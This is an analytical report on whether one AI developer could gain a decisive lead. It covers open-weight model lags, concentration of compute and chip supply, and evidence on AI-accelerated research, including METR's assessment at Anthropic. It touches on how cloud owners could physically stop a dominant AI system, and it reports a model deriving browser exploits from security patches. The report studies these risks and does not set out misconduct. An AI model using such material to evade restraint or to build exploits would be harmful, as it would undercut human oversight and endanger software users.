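In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 ECI points. For early 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points. Both are averages over a period, not lags measured on release day. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights at the end of July. If no other open model had passed it, it would have been about 190 days behind when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and its lag would have averaged nearly five months over that period.

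The kind of test makes a larger difference. A study posted on LessWrong in about May 2026 used 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. At each five-point step in percentage score, it measured how many months after the first closed model the first open model reached that score. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Some of the difference is probably because developers train on tasks like those in the public tests, or on the questions themselves. Some may be because testers pay outside companies to run open models, and a badly configured copy scores lower than it should.

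A comparison by Amazon (2026) shows the same pattern within one set of models. Amazon ran them on public benchmarks and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo | GPT-5.5 (April) | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, software) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) |
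| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 6.3 | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 55.3 | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.3 | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) |

K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on DeepSWE, so it had no lag on that test. On the private software tasks, it did slightly better than GPT-5.5, released six and a half months before K3.1 Pro's weights, and far worse than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 80.8. Amazon chose the private tasks, and its own model, Ergo, came first among the open ones. That lead deserves some suspicion, though Amazon had less to gain from making K3.1 Pro look weak against Claude.

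In the two private rows, K3.1 Pro solved about two-thirds as many of the ordinary software tasks as the best closed model, but less than a fifth as many of the very long ones. A lag in months doesn't show this difference, and the long tasks matter most for agents working alone.

Estimates for hacking skills fall between the public and private figures. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks it matched models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3. Open models also trailed by about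 seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

All of these lags are measured against public closed models, so the lag behind the labs' private ones is probably longer.

### Whether the lag has shrunk since DeepSeek-R1

Estimates of how long DeepSeek took to catch up with OpenAI's o1-preview differ. Raschka counts 130 days from the release of o1-preview to that of DeepSeek-R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, used different tests and found that DeepSeek caught up only with an updated R1 in May 2025, after eight and a half months.

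Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A closed lab introduces a new kind of ability, such as reasoning or agent work, and open models then catch up, taking half as long each time. In the current cycle, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Both were faster than the earlier eight and a half months, but a drop to six months is closer to a third than a half, and three cycles are too few to establish a rule. There is also reason not to read too much into the scores, because Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 beat it on their tests.

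AISI's results support the same conclusion, since it had measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking tasks through most of 2025. But the LessWrong study found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1 and has grown since on both public and private tests. The rise in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is weaker evidence of growth, because the first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argued in February that the gap was holding at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine. This caution is more convincing because Lambert builds open models and is one of their best-known advocates.

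Much of the disagreement comes from coding. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured the lag on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis tracks. The average stayed just under five months, but the lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks grew moderately. So the lag has probably shrunk since R1 for coding and everyday agent work, and held steady or grown for most other skills. The best single estimate for general ability in late 2026 seems to be about six months, with about three on public agent tests and as many as ten on private ones.

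Dborin's post is better known for its forecast that the lag of open-weight models would reach zero around 3 December 2026, which Dborin didn't believe. The lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index had been falling since the summer of 2024, and in June 2026 Dborin extended a straight line through the points to get that date.

On that day K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and it was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. It was closer on the index that Dborin had used. Willison reports that on 23 October it scored 55 on that index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. The top score in early September was 53, so K3.1 Pro was less than two months behind at that point. But Opus 5.5 was already on sale on 23 October, so by the forecast date of 3 December the lag was at least 41 days even on that index.

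The straight line had little to support it anyway, since followers have less to copy as they draw level.

### What a lag leaves out

A government or company may be free to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. A top consumer graphics card holds 24 to 32 gigabytes, about a fiftieth of that, so only someone with data-centre hardware can run K3 at a useful speed. K3.1 Pro is about the same size.

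Most users therefore rent open models from hosting companies, which have become large. Cloutier and colleagues report that one of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. Competition keeps the hosts' prices close to cost, but a leader or a government could still pressure them much more easily than it could find every private copy.

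In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Data from May 2026 suggest that this still roughly holds. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. That score is between those of OpenAI's o1, then 14 months old, and o3, then ten months old, although its margin of error covers both. If the pattern continues, a model that scores close to Fable 5.1 on these tests will run on a good home computer by about the end of 2027.

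The lag also doesn't measure price. AISI, like its American counterpart, found open models cheap for their ability. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, it paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are list prices, and newer closed models are cheaper than the ones AISI used. But once open models can do a task, a leader that charges much more for it will lose customers. The leader has no open competitor on its newest abilities until between three and ten months after they first go on sale.

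A leader that keeps finding new abilities can always have some that nobody else offers, but while open release continues, it can't keep any one of them to itself for much longer than a year.

### Whether developers will keep publishing

Publishing weights gives away what a lab sells, so each developer needs a reason to do it. Few customers can run a model as large as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro themselves, so many will pay Moonshot for access even though the weights are free. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens, half what Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. Foreign companies that would never send their data to a Chinese server can run the model on their own servers or through a local host. Lambert adds that Chinese labs build on one another's work, so a lab that publishes gets improvements back. With K3, Moonshot also released a technical report and some of the software it uses to run agents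 at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

These reasons weaken as a lab catches up, because it has more to lose by giving its best model away. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, but two months later it offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through its API. It did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026, while still publishing small models. Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025 but kept the weights of Muse Spark private a year later. It has since partly reversed that decision, and Amazon's comparison includes Muse Spark Open, which solved 56.6 per cent of DeepSWE.

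OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. The open model scored about nine points lower than GPT-5 on the ECI, a gap equal to almost eight months of progress, so it was little threat to OpenAI's own sales. Labs that sell access to the best model will probably keep publishing only weaker models, if they publish any.

Companies that sell something other than models have a steadier motive to release them openly. Amazon rents out computers, so a free model that attracts customers to them can pay for itself. Anyone can download Amazon's Ergo, but Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that a "Turbo" version on Amazon's own chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, more than five times the speed of the standard service. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, reports that Amazon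 also says customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. Lambert expects governments to want open models for a similar reason, as the only way for most countries to start developing their own AI.

The risk of misuse may limit what developers publish more than commercial motives do. In October, Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. From the fixes, the model worked out how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A day after that report, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reopened that question, following a wave of serious software flaws that came to light that month.

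Some open-weight labs have started to hold things back. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro and cut hacking data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Users can often undo a model's training to refuse requests. Removing a skill should last longer, though a determined user could presumably train some of it back in. If other labs copy Moonshot, open models could stay close to the frontier on office work and fall well behind on hacking, where a leader's monopoly would be most dangerous.

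Governments have done less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models did not cover open ones as of August. The head of Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights, defends open release by arguing that a system that stops one attack can help others fend off millions. Critics reply that attackers can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Even a strict American law would bind only American developers and hosts, and it would come too late for models people have already downloaded.

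China could do more to slow open release, since the best open models come from there. If its labs stopped releasing open models, the next generation would come from companies such as Amazon. On Raschka's December figures, that would lengthen the lag from about three months to six. Some open release will probably continue through 2027 whatever the leading labs decide, because Amazon and the makers of weaker models gain from it.

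## Measuring who controls the computing power

Running a large open-weight model requires data-centre chips, and a few companies own most of them. Labs use some of their compute for research and training, which produce better models, and the rest for inference, which means running finished models for users. The amount left for inference determines how many copies can work at the same time.

OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025 and more than half in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research compute covers experiments, final training runs, synthetic data generation, and models that labs never release, as Denain and Wu explain.

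Research and inference compete for the same chips. A lab that split its compute evenly between them and then moved all its research chips to inference could run about twice as many copies of its model, for as long as it was willing to stop research. Saudi Arabia keeps idle oil wells, but labs have no idle chips because demand exceeds supply, so this is probably the fastest way for a lab to expand and undercut a rival. Outsiders can't easily see a lab doing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how labs allocate their compute, along with two other measures.

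### How much each lab uses

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs get. Epoch AI therefore estimates the computing power each lab has for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips. The table gives these estimates for December 2025 in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals.

| Lab | Compute used | Interval | Share of the five | Main owners of the chips |
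|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | SpaceX |

The total is about 6.1 million, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the five shares is about 2,220, so compute was about as concentrated as it would be among 4.5 equal labs. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. If DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its interval and the others were at their central estimates, its share would be 36 per cent, still well short of dominance.

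Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how certain each estimate is. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch estimated the number of chips from that figure and the mix of models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million chips, close to the first estimate.

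The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That is nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the difference. If Anthropic's power were also 42 per cent of OpenAI's, its share would fall to 13 per cent and the index would rise to about 2,320.

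The estimate for DeepMind involves more guesswork. Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, of which perhaps 3.4 million were installed and running. About half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models use 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, which comes to 46 per cent of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

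### The rest of the world's chips

The five labs' shares are much smaller when measured against all the AI chips in the world. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Data centres take time to install them, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI therefore used roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, and the five labs together probably used less than half.

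Sites like Instagram use much of the computing power outside the five labs to recommend posts and adverts. Smaller labs, companies that host open-weight models, and projects in robotics, biology and video generation use some of the remainder. If thousands of users shared all the computing power outside the five labs, the index for the world would be only about 325 to 580, the same as if 17 to 31 users had equal shares.

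The five-lab figures better indicate who can put millions of strong agents to work within a few weeks. The world figure matters more over a year or two, when competitors have time to expand. For example, a company could switch many of its chips from choosing adverts to running language models if a leading lab's terms became bad enough.

Epoch's counts also leave out the copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs on its own chips for its own customers. Including them could add up to 25 per cent to OpenAI's total. OpenAI may have no operational control over these copies and probably couldn't move the chips to research, so they give it less power than the same number of copies in its own fleet.

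### Owners and tenants

Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than its use. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their share at over 70 per cent, and Google's alone at about 25 per cent. All except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out much of what they own.

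A lab that rents its chips depends on their owner in several ways. One is price, which the owner can raise when chips are scarce. Anthropic told investors that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company blamed the short-term commitments for most of its swing from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. Short-term compute made up about $5 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill that quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*.

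A landlord may also be able to take the chips back. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceXAI all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. According to Forkast, the rent is about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. The investment firm InterCapital describes a lease of that size that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

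Colossus 1 alone held a quarter as much compute as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Losing it would hurt Anthropic less now that the company has grown, but at the full rate the lease would make up more than a third of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic and has its own models to train on the same chips.

The arrangement shows how renting can concentrate the use of computing power even when ownership doesn't change. Moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures would raise Anthropic's share from 19 to 24 per cent, cut SpaceXAI's from 10 to 5, and lift the index from 2,220 to about 2,360. SpaceX was expanding its newer data centre at the same time, so its actual loss of compute was probably smaller than this.

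Cloud providers have reasons not to cut off the AI developers that rent computing power from them. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April, according to Fortune. Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and Amazon sells Claude to its own customers. Amazon would lose on all three if it cut Anthropic off. Its preferred shares carry no votes, so its influence on Anthropic comes mostly through their contracts.

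Labs that rent computing power can also spread their risk across suppliers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic deliberately divides its compute among Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. A lab with several suppliers can survive the loss of one, though its software has to work on different kinds of chips. Morningstar also warns that contracted capacity may not yet have power and permits.

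Long contracts create a different weakness, because Anthropic must pay its cloud bills while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). By November its commitments had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). A producer with bills that size can't easily hold back output to support a cartel price, because it needs the revenue from every chip.

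Anthropic wants to rent less of its computing power. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres under a project called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to replace its expensive short-term capacity as the project comes online. Until then, a few cloud companies could physically stop most of the copies of Claude and GPT. A dominant AI system on rented chips would therefore be easier for outsiders to restrain than one whose maker owned all the hardware, provided the chips' owners noticed a problem and were willing to lose the rent.

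### Spending in 2026 and the shares a year ahead

Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate close to $40 billion. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

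The table below projects the December 2025 shares forward under three assumptions. OpenAI's compute grows threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, in line with their spending. The other three labs' compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate at which the world's compute capacity grew in one year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Differences in price per chip between labs stay the same.

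| Lab | Growth per year | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3-fold | 28% | 29% | 28% |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 19% | 26% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.6-fold | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| Meta | 2.6-fold | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| SpaceXAI | 2.6-fold | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | | 2,220 | 2,280 | 2,480 |

On these assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic are now close to equal, and Anthropic passes OpenAI around April 2027. Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May also have the two companies close to equal at the end of 2026, with 5 to 6 gigawatts each. That would be about three times OpenAI's power at the end of 2025 and four times Anthropic's.

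The result for Anthropic is probably a little high, because part of its extra spending went on higher chip rents. Anthropic hasn't published the premium it paid for short-term compute. If that compute cost 50 per cent more per chip than the rest of its compute, its compute would have grown about 3.3-fold, and its share in December 2026 would be 23 per cent instead of 26.

But better chips could help OpenAI and Anthropic keep a larger share. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing power at least quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. If each dollar that OpenAI and Anthropic spend buys 1.3 times as much computing power as a year earlier, and the other three labs still grow 2.6-fold, the two leaders would have 32 and 29 per cent in December 2026.

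The assumption about Google is the least secure. Shipments by Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic uses some of Google's TPUs, so not all of that growth will go to DeepMind.

The two leaders' compute can grow faster than the world's total only for a limited time. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry, whose customers already spend close to $1 trillion a year. Continued fourfold growth would then require that spending to more than double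 every year.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch expects the limit to come from the economy as a whole. Demand isn't the obstacle either, since Stewart reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Whatever the limit, the example ends with two labs holding about 40 per cent each if they split their combined share equally. The industry would be far more concentrated than it is today, but neither lab would be dominant.

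### China's shortage

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. That was less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, and Epoch AI finds that the Chinese share has been falling. If China's six leading AI firms had divided all of this compute equally, each would have had about a tenth of what OpenAI used. Their actual shares of it were smaller, because other Chinese companies need chips too.

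The shortage comes partly from American export controls, which bar the sale of the most powerful chips to China. Nvidia designed weaker chips, such as the H800 and H20, to fit the rules. When Washington tightened the controls on the H20, official Nvidia exports paused, and over the following year Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power. That comparison uses the chips' specified speeds, and Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the H200, which is more advanced than the H20.

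The 5 per cent figure leaves out two sources of compute. Chinese labs rent chips in other countries, so Moonshot fears new American rules on access to chips abroad. Smugglers also bring chips into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a difference that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch also cites an outside estimate that smugglers brought in over 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Closing China's gap with the American cloud companies would take millions of chips.

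Money is a further constraint. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Large groups such as Alibaba can buy chips with money from their other businesses, but a specialist like Moonshot would probably struggle to match an American lab's chip fleet even if Washington lifted every restriction.

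China's limited compute gives it little chance of producing a dominant system soon. If the government had given every AI chip in the country to a single lab at the end of 2025, that lab would have had about as much compute as Meta's, and this comparison doesn't account for the Chinese lab's lag in capability. But export controls have also pushed China to build its own chips, which American companies can't withhold. A bloc of American systems would therefore face a small group of competitors whose chip supply it couldn't cut off.

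### Whether chip suppliers could pick a winner

When chips are scarce, sellers can favour one lab, and Nvidia is much larger than any other seller. Epoch AI estimates that it had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world's total. Nvidia would have little to gain from making one lab dominant, since a lab that bought most of its chips could bargain down the price. It already depends to some extent on its largest users. Nvidia said in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through the cloud companies that buy its chips.

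Rival chipmakers have the opposite reason to spread supply, because they want customers that Nvidia doesn't control. Forkast reports that AMD is committing to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside two gigawatts of its chips, and that a financing vehicle buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic already uses at least three kinds of chips, counting Amazon's and the Nvidia chips at Colossus, so a single chipmaker could slow it down but couldn't cut off its entire supply.

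Google is the one company that could concentrate compute by its own decision. It designs its own chips, owns more compute than anyone else and competes at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind probably pays less than half as much for compute as a lab that rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company. If Google had given DeepMind all 3.4 million H100-equivalents it was running at the end of 2025, DeepMind's share of the five labs' compute would have risen from 26 to 43 per cent. The share would have risen further because Anthropic would have lost the chips it rents from Google.

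Google has so far not diverted all its chips to DeepMind. It expected its cloud business to take slightly more than half of its machine-learning compute in 2026, and it kept renting chips to a lab whose models were beating its own. Diverting them all would mean giving up that rent and weakening the systems that choose its adverts, for a lead that, judging by the past two years, would be only a few months. Google would probably do so only if it expected a short lead to grow by itself.

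## Testing whether AI-driven research could turn a small lead into a large one

A small lead would grow by itself if AI did enough of the work of improving AI. The lab with the best model would improve it faster than rivals could improve theirs, and the better model would speed up the lab's research again. If this feedback is strong, the near-tie between the leading labs in late 2026 is a poor guide to who will be ahead in 2028.

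### The argument since 1965

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, so it could build a better one. He called the result of this loop an "intelligence explosion". *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) traces the modern idea of recursive self-improvement to Yudkowsky's writing in the 2000s about an AI whose task is to redesign its own thinking. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected projects to copy and buy improvements from one another, so they would all speed up together.

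Bostrom compared the time gap between projects with the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that leap takes days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will finish it before anyone else starts, but the same lead hardly matters if the leap takes decades.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that progress would be gradual. He expected someone to build an AI that is useful for research before anyone builds one that is superb at it, so the speed-up should be visible for years and attract many investors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, replied in 2019 that slow change can still give one project a decisive lead. If progress speeds up but rivals need as many months as before to copy the leader, each month of delay puts them further behind than it used to.

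### When better software keeps producing better software

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition for research to keep speeding up without more chips. Each doubling of the total research done to date must yield more than one doubling of software quality, meaning how much useful work a given chip can do.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research a month. If each doubling of research yields one doubling of software, every new doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, but the AI also works twice as fast by then, so each doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if research yields more than that, and slows if it yields less, because the research needed then grows faster than the AI's speed. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes six months.

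| Doublings of software per doubling of research | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

In the last row, any number of doublings would fit into 29 months. Some physical limit would stop the process before then, but a lab that got even ten doublings ahead of its rivals would have software about a thousand times better than theirs.

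Nobody has measured the yield well, because labs added chips and staff while improving their software. The condition also applies only once AI does nearly all the research. Before then, AI can speed up research a good deal without the process becoming self-sustaining.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

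METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or to 3.

Anthropic is moving at about 1.9 times its old pace, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase. If that is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors influenced its start in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described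 "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other developers. If that is true, Anthropic knows things about building models that its rivals don't, and keeping them private slows the rivals down. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered.

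Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

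### Whether Anthropic sped up or caught up

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, gives another explanation. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, about when labs turned to reasoning models. nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration happened at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each lab therefore roughly doubled its pace once, at different times. Anthropic's jump may be the same gain from reasoning models that OpenAI had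 already made, in which case Anthropic was catching up.

Catching up probably explains part of Anthropic's jump, but if that were the whole explanation, the top score among all labs should have kept rising at its usual rate. Unless a recalculation inflated the later scores, the top score rose almost twice as fast as usual between June and late November 2026, and OpenAI ended level with Anthropic. So progress at the frontier probably sped up in 2026, at two or more labs.

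The size of the acceleration also depends on where the analyst puts the bend in the trend line. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates from the spring. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. Estimates based on a short run of strong models can vary widely.

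dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the case for a single jump is strongest if you look only at public models. Adding Anthropic's unreleased ones shows that the faster growth continued.

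### How much of the research AI already does

The labs' own figures all suggest that AI is doing more of their R&D, although each lab has chosen what to measure. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the best-known figure, Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026. In February the share was under 1 per cent. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI did, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

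An AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work in the data was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, and none was fully autonomous. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection rests on about six months of data, which Claude itself graded.

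Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that this had recently been the growth rate of researchers' use, valued at what outside customers would pay. A year of monthly doublings would multiply use by 4,096, so the doubling has to stop soon. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's claim that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

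OpenAI believes it has built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs and completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. If improving a model needs all of these skills, the weakest one could limit how fast models improve.

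More output also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred that, assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents had at least doubled what each researcher achieves. Others at METR disagreed. A reader of Kwa's note objected that making code easier to produce lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

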